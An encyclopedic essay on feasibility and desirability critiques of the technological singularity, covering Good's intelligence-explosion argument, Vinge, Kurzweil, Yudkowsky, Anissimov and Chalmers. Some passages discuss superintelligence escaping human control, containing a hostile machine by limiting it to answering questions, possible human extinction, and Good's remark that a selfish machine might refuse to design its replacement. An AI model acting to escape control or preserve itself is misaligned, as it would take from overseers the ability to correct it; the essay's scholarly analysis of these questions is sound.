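# Feasibility and Desirability Critiques of the Singularity

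## What the singularity is and how its critics were sorted into two camps

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of machines far more intelligent than humans, after which human affairs would change radically. Its proponents usually expect it to come through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines quickly designs a more intelligent one. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the event in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

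Critics of the singularity make two kinds of argument. Some argue that it cannot happen, or will not happen in the way or at the time claimed (feasibility critiques). Others argue that it would be bad, or that bringing it about would be wrong (desirability critiques). Someone can accept either argument and reject the other. For example, one person might consider superintelligence (a system that far surpasses the best humans in practically all intellectual work) a pleasant fantasy, while another might expect it with near certainty and think it would be a catastrophe.

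### Good's argument and its condition

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, and published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument has the following steps.

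1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

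Good left the fourth step implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design. Since humans designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor.

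Good moved from "could" to "would" within a sentence, but a machine able to design a better one might never do it. Chalmers therefore made his prediction of ever more intelligent machines conditional on each one doing what it is capable of. Good had recognized at least one form of the problem, that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested that it could improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

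So far the argument predicts the explosion without addressing whether it would be welcome. Good turns to that in his next sentence. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only on the condition that it is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. The explosion itself doesn't require docility, since a disobedient machine could design its successors just as well as an obedient one. But docility determines whether the explosion would do people any good, because without it they couldn't stop inventing and rely on the machine's inventions. The condition is also odd, since people already more or less control a machine that is willing to explain how to control it.

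Good had separated the two matters even earlier. In his 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine is good enough to design a better one. He thought that whether it led to utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled things, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving humans. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

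Later writers often dropped the condition. Chalmers ended his quotation at "need ever make", with a full stop where Good had a comma. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complained of the habit in an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, published as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. According to Barrat, Good did not think humans would know how to control such a machine, so the machine would have to tell them. The omission removes a warning from the most quoted passage in the subject, but it would be unfair to make much of it in Chalmers's case, because a few pages later he listed an end to the human race among the dangers of an explosion and a cure for all known diseases among the benefits. He also gave separate parts of his paper to whether an explosion will happen and to how people might get a good outcome from one.

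### What people have meant by "singularity"

Vinge (1993) used the word "singularity", which Good never had, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He meant the change that would follow the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He thought these entities might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the human brain, and said he would be surprised if they appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He described the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded". Vinge quoted Good's sentence, including its condition, but thought Good had not taken the idea far enough, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

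Kurzweil predicts the singularity by plotting the growth of technologies such as computing and brain scanning, finding that they improve exponentially, and projecting the curves forward. An entry on the forum LessWrong gives his predicted date as 2045.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 and had come to urge research into making such machines safe by 2007. In a post on the institute's blog that year, he complained that people were mixing several ideas together. He separated three schools of thought and gave each a "core" claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

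The core claim of the accelerating change school, which he associated with Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect roughly as much change in the future as in the past will underestimate it. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive.

Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, the future becomes wholly unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

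The intelligence explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, holds that minds improved by technology will make better technology for improving minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that the future after that point is predictable and that the machines will not speed up progress.

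Critics therefore have to say which singularity they are attacking. Evidence that technologies do not follow smooth exponential curves weakens Kurzweil's predicted dates but does not affect Good's argument. Chalmers imagined computer designers who double the speed of their machines in every two years of work, and who are themselves machines running on the new hardware. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on, so speed would pass every finite level within four years. That would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, though Chalmers granted that it is almost certainly physically impossible. He used the term for an explosion by Good's mechanism, which could stop at a physical limit and still leave humans far below the machines in intelligence. He meant neither the strict sense nor the loose one, which covers any very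 rapid change with unpredictable results.

None of these definitions settles whether the event would be good, and the omission caused some friction. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a magazine article from summer 2010, describes Yudkowsky politely attacking Kurzweil from the audience at futurist symposia in the early 2000s. He asked whether the singularity was good or bad, and what people could do about it. According to the article, Kurzweil had no answer. The account gives no date or transcript, and its writer was unsympathetic to both men's projects, so it is weak evidence of what Kurzweil would have said with more time to think. But it fits their disagreement. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was merely predicting the singularity, when the outcome could be dreadful and depended on what people did beforehand.

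### Anissimov's two camps

The division into feasibility and desirability critiques appears under those names in *Criticisms of the Singularity*, the seventh part of a series by Michael Anissimov and Roko Mijic in the magazine *GOOD*. The series began on 16 November 2009 with a promise of new posts every Monday, which would put the seventh part at about 28 December. Anissimov, who wrote that part, was media director of the Singularity Institute and a co-organiser of its annual Singularity Summit. His biographical note called him an "evangelist for friendly artificial intelligence".

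Anissimov wrote that criticisms of the singularity generally fall into two camps, feasibility and desirability. He gave two examples of feasibility criticisms and said they were the most common.

He called one of them the Imago Dei objection, after the doctrine that God created humans in his own image. On this view, humans are sacred, so the idea of artificially creating a superior being seems dubious. And if a superior being were possible, God would presumably have made us that way to begin with. Anissimov answered that science and common sense show human intelligence to have many shortcomings, more in some people than in others, so technology may improve on it in the long run.

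This refutes the idea that the human mind is the best possible mind, but it does not show that humans can build a better one. A believer who thinks God limited people on purpose can accept all of it. The objection also fits poorly among feasibility critiques, because the idea that humans are sacred sounds more like a reason not to make a superior being than a reason one could not exist.

The other example, the Microsoft Windows objection, is that no one can expect superintelligent robots this century when programmers cannot even produce a decent operating system. Anissimov replied that operating systems turn out badly because huge numbers of programmers work on them without a coherent theory they can agree on. In optics and aerospace, large teams cooperate well because tested theories narrow down what the final product can be. He argued that artificial intelligence could reach and surpass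 the human level "if it one day has such an organizing theory", but admitted that only pieces that might fit into one existed. His reply explains why bad operating systems do not prove superintelligence impossible, but it is weakened by making superintelligence depend on a theory that nobody had discovered.

Both objections are easy targets. Sixteen years earlier Vinge, who expected the singularity himself, had cited the "widely respected" arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines. Anissimov mentioned neither man. He did say that the philosopher Max More had rejected some of the central propositions after careful study, but he didn't say which ones or why. He had little room in a short magazine column, and its general readers may well have brought up Microsoft Windows more often than Penrose. But he was an advocate, and he both defined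 the two camps and chose who represented them, so his selection is not a fair basis for judging feasibility critiques.

He treated desirability critiques more warmly, writing "I am very sympathetic to many of these", but he discussed only the concern that if humans build a more intelligent species, it might replace them. He said it certainly could, and that evolution and human history strongly support the possibility. His first response was that superintelligence seems hard to avoid eventually, because people want to be smarter and want smarter machines to do more of their work.

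That response does not answer the fear of being replaced, because a singularity that no one can prevent may still be dreadful. Anissimov had moved from whether the singularity is desirable to whether people could prevent it, a question that neither of his two camps covers. Vinge had treated that question separately, under the heading "Can the Singularity be Avoided?" He considered that the singularity might never happen, then argued that if it can happen it will, because competitors would seize any advantage that others gave up. Finally, he asked how bad the result could be and answered "Pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility. Anissimov did not claim to have invented the two-way division, and in substance it was plainly older than his article.

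His second response does address the worry. He argued that contempt for weaker beings is an emotion that animals evolved through natural selection, and that no cosmic law makes powerful beings feel it. Engineers could design a superintelligence to be empathetic from the start, and it would have no evolved urge to discard that empathy as it improved itself. If superintelligence came from enhancing humans instead, the most compassionate people could be enhanced first. Success might end poverty, and even disease and aging, but failure might mean extinction, and he pointed to what humans are doing to other animals.

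Anissimov used evolutionary history to show that replacement is a real danger, but then said that Darwinian dynamics probably would not govern a designed mind, which makes evolutionary history a poor guide to what such a mind would do. These claims are consistent only if the danger comes from carelessly built machines and well-built ones are safe. In that case the worry about replacement stands until somebody shows how to build such machines safely, and Anissimov did not claim that anyone had.

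Anissimov defined the singularity he was defending as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, "impressively more intelligent than humans". This is less than an intelligence explosion, since it involves no chain of machines designing better machines and sets no pace for what follows. The opening part of the series, *Singularity 101*, mentions Good's explosion only as an earlier idea that Vinge's resembles. A critic who grants that engineers will one day build a machine cleverer than any human, but doubts that it would set off an explosion, rejects the singularity as Chalmers used the word but could accept it as Anissimov did.

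### The same division elsewhere

Criticism of transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds through technology, commonly divides along the same line. Practical criticisms hold that the movement's goals, such as radical life extension and uploading minds into computers, are unlikely to be achieved. Ethical criticisms hold that people should not pursue these goals even if they are achievable. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist trained as a physicist, took the distinction for granted when he spoke to Maisonneuve outside the 2009 Singularity Summit. He said he could accept disagreement with critics who thought the singularity was impossible or undesirable, but he could not stand being treated as a naïve science fiction fan with no grasp of politics.

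Students at Stanford University organised a website on the singularity in 2010–11 in much the same way, but included supporters' arguments alongside critics'. It had four headings: arguments for the singularity's feasibility, arguments against its feasibility, negative impacts on society and positive impacts. The content also differs slightly, because listing good and bad effects does not settle whether the good outweighs the bad, or whether anyone has the right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

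Prisco's complaint points to criticism that does not fit neatly into either camp. Maisonneuve sorted the critics differently, separating those who found the claims too far ahead of the scientific evidence from those who faulted the movement for ignoring politics and culture. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, belonged to the second group. He expected non-biological intelligent systems to arrive and transform society, but he disputed the story of a great rupture between humans and machines. He argued that people write the software and would continue to shape what it did, and he thought the story's tellers had left out most of what it means to be an intelligent social being. His criticism is partly about feasibility, since it denies that events will take the course described, and partly an objection to the outlook of the people describing it.

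Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism, fits even less well. In August 2009, a few months before the article in *GOOD*, he answered Anissimov on his own blog, Amor Mundi (2009). Anissimov had embraced "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance" as goals and asked how people could achieve them. Carrico replied that he did not think them achievable, and denied that this was because he lacked imagination or a can-do attitude. He thought such aspirations were not really "meant to be 'achieved' in the first place". Unlike an engineer who calls a machine impossible, Carrico did not even agree with the promoters about what they were trying to build.

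## What it means to call the singularity infeasible or undesirable

People who agree on what a singularity is can still mean four different things when they call it infeasible.

1. It is physically impossible. A law of nature rules it out, no matter who tries or for how long.
2. Humans lack the means to build it, although nature permits it.
3. Progress will not run away. Humans may build a machine more intelligent than themselves, but no rapid chain of better machines will follow.
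4. It will not come by a given date.

If a law of nature rules out the singularity, nobody has the means to build it and every forecast of its date is wrong. But a lack of means or a wrong forecast does not show that a law of nature rules it out. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021. Neither happened by its date, though Yudkowsky had dropped his forecast years before 2021. These failures are a reason to distrust the next forecast, but they do not refute Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which contains no date. Chalmers defended the argument for an explosion, but wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He therefore disagreed with Kurzweil's prediction of 2030, though he still thought human-level AI more likely than not before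 2100.

Physical impossibility is a sound objection to the strict mathematical singularity. It would work against Good's intelligence explosion only if human brains were already close to the physical limit, which Chalmers thought unlikely.

Someone can reject the idea of runaway progress and still accept nearly all the other claims about the singularity. In *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, the legal academic John Danaher (2012) arranged the possible views on a scale. It runs from belief in an intelligence explosion, to belief in machines more intelligent than humans but no explosion, to belief in machines of only human-level intelligence, to belief in none of these. He pointed out that machines more intelligent than humans would bring many of the same good and bad consequences even without an explosion, though perhaps less severe ones. A critic who refutes the explosion therefore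 hasn't ruled out these benefits and harms.

### Target, method and time

Political philosophers have studied the word "feasible" closely because people so often dismiss proposed reforms as infeasible. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith analysed feasibility as a relation between agents, their actions, the outcomes they pursue and the historical context. On this view, the claim that the singularity is infeasible is incomplete unless it specifies which outcome is meant, by what action and when. It also helps to say who would act.

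Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, used the example of picking all the grapes in a vineyard before they go bad. This is feasible if an idle fruit-pickers' union is nearby, but infeasible or barely feasible if there is only one picker. The deadline can go unstated because everyone roughly knows how long grapes last. When the deadline is less obvious, she argued, no one can decisively call an outcome infeasible without being fairly explicit about when and where it is supposed to happen.

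Chalmers's labels help specify which level of machine intelligence a critique is about. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A good argument against AI++ may not apply to AI+.

An objection to one method of creating AI may not apply to another. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules, and Chalmers replied that an artificial system need not follow them either. Chalmers also noted that a perfect software copy of a human brain would be AI but not AI+, since making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the original. He expected methods that engineers can keep improving, such as machine learning, to go beyond the human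 level. So one can consistently call AI+ infeasible by brain emulation alone but feasible by machine learning.

Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017) distinguishes what is feasible absolutely, given the true laws of science and the resources that exist, from what is feasible relative to the knowledge of a period. Space flight was infeasible in the relative sense in the early twentieth century, although the laws of nature allowed it. The Microsoft Windows objection, that people who cannot write a decent operating system will not build superintelligence, is about relative feasibility, so it could stop applying as knowledge improves.

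Time also matters because people can gain abilities. Lawford-Smith could not speak Portuguese, but she could enrol in a class, so in a longer-term sense she was able to speak it. The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on humans having an ability of this kind. They need only be able to build a machine that can design a better machine, and so on, without knowing how to design AI++ themselves. Even if a critic is right that no human could ever design a mind so far above our own, that objection may not address the argument.

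### Hard and soft constraints

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed two tests of feasibility, one categorical and one comparative. In Lawford-Smith's notation, an outcome O is feasible in the categorical sense if some agent has an available action A that gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0

Only hard constraints can make an outcome fail this test. The laws of logic and nature are permanent constraints, so a physically impossible outcome will always fail. A lack of means, such as an absolute limit on budget or workforce, is usually a temporary constraint.

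The comparative test asks how feasible an outcome is. The answer is its probability given the best action available to anyone:

P(O | max A)

Lawford-Smith based an outcome's probability on the best available action because the chance of breaking a window should be the chance when you throw a brick at it, not when you stare at it. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, entrenched institutions, culture and other people's motives, lower this probability without reducing it to zero. For someone building superintelligence, these constraints might be nervous investors or a hostile legislature.

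The agent's own motives do not count as a constraint, because being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. Chalmers similarly predicted superintelligence only in the absence of "defeaters", his word for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, including a decision not to. But the two accounts treat other people's resistance differently. A law against the research would make superintelligence less feasible for a company in Lawford-Smith's sense, while Chalmers would count the law as a defeater, so it would not contradict his conclusion.

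The political theorist David Wiens objected that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false, because the world's stock of money, technology and even motivation is finite, which is as hard a limit as any. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replied that such limits had always counted as hard constraints, but that they do not make every shortage a hard constraint. He also argued that the relevant stock is the one available to the agent in question, not the world's. His reply seems right for the singularity. The finite energy of the universe and a laboratory's electricity bill both limit energy use, but only the laboratory's limit might be overcome by raising more money.

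Treating feasibility as a matter of degree changes what a critic has to prove. Danaher thought a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion would be enough to deserve attention, though he would ignore something as improbable as his car turning into a shark. Persuading him that an explosion is unlikely would therefore not give him a reason to stop thinking about it. His 10 per cent is the chance that the explosion happens, which depends partly on whether anyone tries to cause one, whereas Lawford-Smith's probability assumes that someone does.

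The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2006) used different criteria in *Compass Points*, judging alternatives to capitalism by their desirability, viability and achievability. A viable alternative would, if put into practice, keep producing the benefits that made people want it. His example of an alternative that was not viable was central planning, which socialists tried but which did not deliver what they had hoped. An alternative is achievable if people can get to it from where they are.

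Viability is a useful addition because neither of Anissimov's camps has an obvious place for it. Promoters want superintelligence for what it would do, such as ending disease and poverty, but it might be possible to build the machine and get none of this. Wright's scheme needs an adjustment to allow for that case. He nested his criteria, so that only some desirable alternatives are viable and only some viable ones are achievable, but superintelligence may be achievable without delivering the benefits that would make it viable.

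Wright also observed that the limits of social change depend partly on what people believe the limits are, whereas the speed of light does not. Both social and physical limits bear on the singularity. Enthusiasm won't help if humans are physically unable to build AI+, but the money and talent that go into the attempt depend a good deal on whether people think it can succeed.

### Good for whom, and by what standard

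Calling the singularity undesirable also leaves open whom it would be undesirable for. Danaher noticed this problem in his own definition of an unfriendly machine as one whose goals are opposed to those of "us". If "us" means human beings as they are now, then a future full of contented machines or altered humans may count as a disaster. But Danaher suspected that this might be the wrong way to think about it. Adults don't mourn the values they held as children, and people whose own intelligence had grown along with the machines' might not care that their values had changed.

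Critics who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a singularity would be bad, because they may also use different standards of value. Danaher distinguished objective value (what is best from no particular point of view) from subjective value (what is best from the point of view of one or more agents). If machines replaced humanity and lived far better lives than humans ever had, this might be an improvement by an objective standard that counts everyone's welfare equally, but it would be a catastrophe by the standard of the people replaced.

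A desirability critique may also concern how people reach an outcome rather than the outcome itself. Lawford-Smith imagined a vegan, Jonathan, who runs ten kilometres because someone threatens to put dairy products in his meals. The threat works if all that matters is that he runs, but not if it matters that he runs for his own reasons. Similarly, someone might welcome a world with friendly superintelligence and still object to a few companies creating one without asking anybody else. Lawford-Smith also distinguished the desirability of an outcome from the risk of pursuing it, so a person can want the result and still think the attempt too dangerous.

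Most objections to the singularity take one of two forms. A conditional desirability critique holds that the singularity is undesirable unless some stated condition is met, such as proof that people can control the machines. According to Anissimov, the Singularity Institute and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a good outcome was possible, but only with very careful work to keep the machines' motives friendly to humans as their intelligence grew. An unconditional critique holds that the singularity is undesirable even if the machines do exactly what their makers intend. Danaher reported an objection of this form to human enhancement from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued that enhanced people would probably not share the values of unenhanced people today, and that this could happen even if every enhancement worked as planned.

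The difference determines what would change a critic's mind. Better engineering could satisfy the Singularity Institute but not Agar, who worries about what successful enhancement would bring.

### The four combinations

A person can think the singularity feasible or infeasible, and desirable or undesirable, which gives four positions.

Kurzweil holds that the singularity is both feasible and desirable. In a column for his series with Mijic, Anissimov wrote that Kurzweil "seems to expect a positive outcome with a very high probability".

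Danaher held in 2012 that the singularity was feasible and probably undesirable, at least for the modest target of AI+. He put the probability that someone would create AI+ at about 0.75. He thought its goals were more likely than not to be opposed to ours, even though he also believed, without being certain, that benevolence should increase with intelligence. He was less sure about a full intelligence explosion and declined to give a probability for it.

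It is harder to find people who clearly hold the other two positions, probably because those who consider an event impossible have little reason to say whether they would have welcomed it. Max More, a founder of the modern transhumanist movement, comes closest to thinking the singularity infeasible but desirable. He wants people to overcome their biological limits, yet Anissimov listed him among those who reject some of the central claims about the singularity. However, More may have doubted only that there would be an intelligence explosion, not that more intelligent machines were possible. Carrico comes closest to thinking the singularity both infeasible and undesirable, since he denied that superintelligence was achievable and opposed the movement that wanted it. But he may have opposed the movement without believing that superintelligence would be bad if anyone achieved it.

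All four positions are consistent, even without perfect examples of each, so neither answer entails the other. One person could regret that no machine will ever cure all diseases, and another could be relieved that no machine will ever outwit us, without either contradicting themselves.

### Three hard cases

Some objections concern both feasibility and desirability. Anissimov counted the Imago Dei objection as a feasibility critique, but it contains two claims. The first, that no mind could be better than the human mind, is about feasibility. Chalmers mentioned a secular counterpart, that humans are already about as intelligent as any system could be, and thought it implausible. The other claim is that creating a superior being would violate something sacred, which is an objection to the singularity's desirability.

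On Hamlin's account, even the second claim could count as a matter of feasibility. He argued that values can rule out outcomes that resources and human abilities would allow, and he called this value feasibility. For example, a duty to treat animals properly can prevent us from producing something that we could produce by treating them as mere resources. The usage is coherent but would be misleading here, because a religious prohibition does not stop an engineer who ignores it. Silva likewise faulted Lawford-Smith for bringing morality into her discussion of soft constraints. It is clearer to treat the appeal to sanctity as an unconditional desirability critique, since creating a perfectly obedient superior being would violate sanctity just as much.

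Whether Searle's objection is a feasibility critique depends on what the singularity is taken to require. He argued that a machine could behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, because machines that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they understand anything. By that measure, Searle's claim does not make the singularity less likely. But a singularity that requires machines that really think would be infeasible if his claim were true of every machine we could build.

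Searle's claim may also make the singularity more or less desirable, depending on what one wants from it. Anyone who hopes that our successors will be machines with rich and happy lives should be appalled if it is true, because those machines would experience nothing. Someone who only wants machines to cure diseases may be pleased, because a machine without experiences cannot suffer while it works.

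Finally, some critics say that building a superintelligence is feasible but controlling it is not. Danaher distinguished two views on whether people could control one. The first is that intelligence brings power, so any sufficiently intelligent machine will be able to get what it wants. The second is that people could contain a machine with hostile goals, for example by building it only to answer questions, so that it would be intelligent but unable to act on the world.

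The claim that control is infeasible does not by itself make the singularity undesirable. That conclusion also requires the premise that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably do harm, which someone who believes that great intelligence brings great virtue can reject. A critic who accepts the premise may object to the singularity only until control is proven possible. If control is infeasible, that proof will never come, so in practice she opposes superintelligence as firmly as an unconditional critic does, though she could still change her mind if someone showed that control is possible.

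## Arguments that the singularity cannot happen

Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion has three premises and is arranged so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at the human level or above, "AI+" for AI that exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
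2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. Showing that human-level AI is fifty years away therefore does not refute his argument.

Each premise is also conditional on there being no defeater, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, so predicting one does not refute any of the three. The philosopher Prinz (2012) objected that Chalmers's reasoning implies that the singularity already exists. He argued that if superintelligent beings are likely, they have probably created many simulated worlds, and we probably live in one. Prinz thought our creators would destroy us before we became a threat, or that we might destroy ourselves first.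 Chalmers doubted that simulated people would pose much danger to their creators, and in any case he accepted that his conclusion holds only if no catastrophe intervenes.

Chalmers only partly succeeded in getting his critics to say exactly where they disagreed with him. In a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he counted seven wholehearted sceptics, only three of whom had engaged with the premises in detail.

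### Can a machine equal a human?

Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws. People will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour, and a simulation that behaves like a person is AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

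In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that the mind is not a machine. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, a true sentence that the rules cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so no such set of rules fully describes the human mind. Critics commonly reply that the mathematician knows the sentence is true only if she knows the rules are consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for rules complicated enough to describe a brain. Penrose also argued that no computer program can reproduce human thought, and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can simulate.

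Chalmers thinks both objections fail, but he also argued that even if they were right, they would not rule out the singularity, because it requires an artificial system that need not be a conventional computer. Penrose allowed that the brain is a physical mechanism, so if it uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. They could also in principle build one that uses the non-symbolic processes by which Dreyfus thought the brain works, and the artificial neural networks in today's AI systems work in roughly that way.

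This reply defends the possibility of AI but suggests that it could arrive later, because a device that uses poorly understood quantum processes could be much further off than a faster computer. The reply also does not answer the view that something non-physical drives human behaviour. Chalmers conceded that human-level AI may be impossible if that view is true and engineers cannot reproduce the non-physical part. He is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little evidence that anything non-physical in the mind affects behaviour in a way that a machine could not copy.

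The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a system that computes more than ordinary computers can, and that a chain of machines starting with ordinary computers will therefore never reach AI++. Chalmers answered that AI++ may not need to compute anything that ordinary computers can't. An ordinary computer may in principle be able to do whatever mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein can do, so systems within that limit can vary enormously in intelligence, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that humans are near the top of the range.

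Searle's doubt about whether machines have minds does not affect the premise, since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. Other critics feared that AI would lack understanding (Susan Greenfield), a body (Francis Heylighen) or a culture (Chris Nunn). Chalmers replied that engineers can supply what is missing, for example by giving the machine a robot body and letting it interact with other intelligent systems.

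Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers replied that people could probably simulate individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and he allowed a second century for the remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The estimates keep the premise plausible, but three centuries is a far less exciting prospect than Good and Kurzweil offered.

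The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on one of those planets, so we can infer little about the difficulty from its having evolved here. Intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, is better evidence. Because of this selection effect, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested the premise mainly on emulation.

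A narrower objection is that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never equal humans, even if other machines could. Anthropic, which makes such models, acknowledges this possibility in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write there that the judgement of a great researcher may not come from more computing power and data. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer, the network design that all current leading models use. They consider this unlikely. Even if a new idea is needed, the equivalence premise still stands, because it does not specify a method. The delay could invalidate a forecast for 2030 without affecting one for 2300.

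### Bad software and machines that write software

The Microsoft Windows objection is also directed at the equivalence premise. It holds that programmers who cannot write a decent operating system will not write a superintelligence. Kurzweil had answered a similar worry in *The Singularity Is Near* by arguing that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complicated, because a modest amount of genetic information specifies it. Anissimov answered in 2009 that AI might surpass humans if the field found an organizing theory. Engineers have since made a great deal of progress without such a theory by training large neural networks on huge quantities of text and code, and the networks learned to write software.

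Favaro and Clark report that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In one project, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

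These figures come from a company describing a product it sells, so they deserve some caution. But even if the true figures were half as high, they would be hard to reconcile with the Windows objection. Its proponents argued that superintelligence is impossible because handwritten software is so poor, but it now looks as if nobody has to write the intelligent part by hand.

The equivalence premise has not been established. A programmer who carries out other people's plans very well may be unable to decide what is worth building. Favaro and Clark say that a large gap remains between Claude and skilled humans in choosing goals, and that people are still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Reliability is also a problem. When Anthropic tested an automated Claude reviewer on old changes to its code, the company found that the reviewer would have caught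 about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, a useful share but still a minority.

### From the human level to beyond it

Chalmers based the extension premise on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot produce more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Machine learning seems extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

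A critic could deny the extension premise by saying that humans are already near the greatest possible intelligence, that there is no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. Chalmers found all three implausible. It would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit, and just as surprising if our ability to build minds stopped just before we could build one more intelligent than our own.

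Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design a better one. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution may produce intelligence in a way quite unlike ours, which would not require such self-knowledge. In a narrow example of this, Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI system and asks them to make it run faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The task had a fixed goal and a simple measure of success, so the results are weak evidence about general intelligence.

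### Is intelligence one quantity?

All three premises compare minds by how intelligent they are, and some critics doubt that such a quantity exists. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give a talk on the subject, complained in a post carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. The published paper does define them, but it defines AI++ by comparison with the gap in intelligence between a human and a mouse, which nobody knows how to measure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that any measure humans devise would be too human-centred to apply to other minds. Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure would at least capture something humans care about.

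His more thorough answer restated the argument without the concept of intelligence. Suppose a system with more of some ability G, perhaps programming ability, is proportionately better at creating further systems with G. Suppose also that people can create a system with more G than they have. Then G will grow from one generation of systems to the next. If each generation has 10 per cent more than the last, G will have grown a hundredfold after 49 generations. Any other ability that rises with G, such as scientific reasoning, will grow too.

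This more careful version of the argument reveals a weakness, which is that machines might become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at anything else. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle. He thought scientific ability was more likely than happiness to rise with programming ability, and he left open how far most other abilities would follow.

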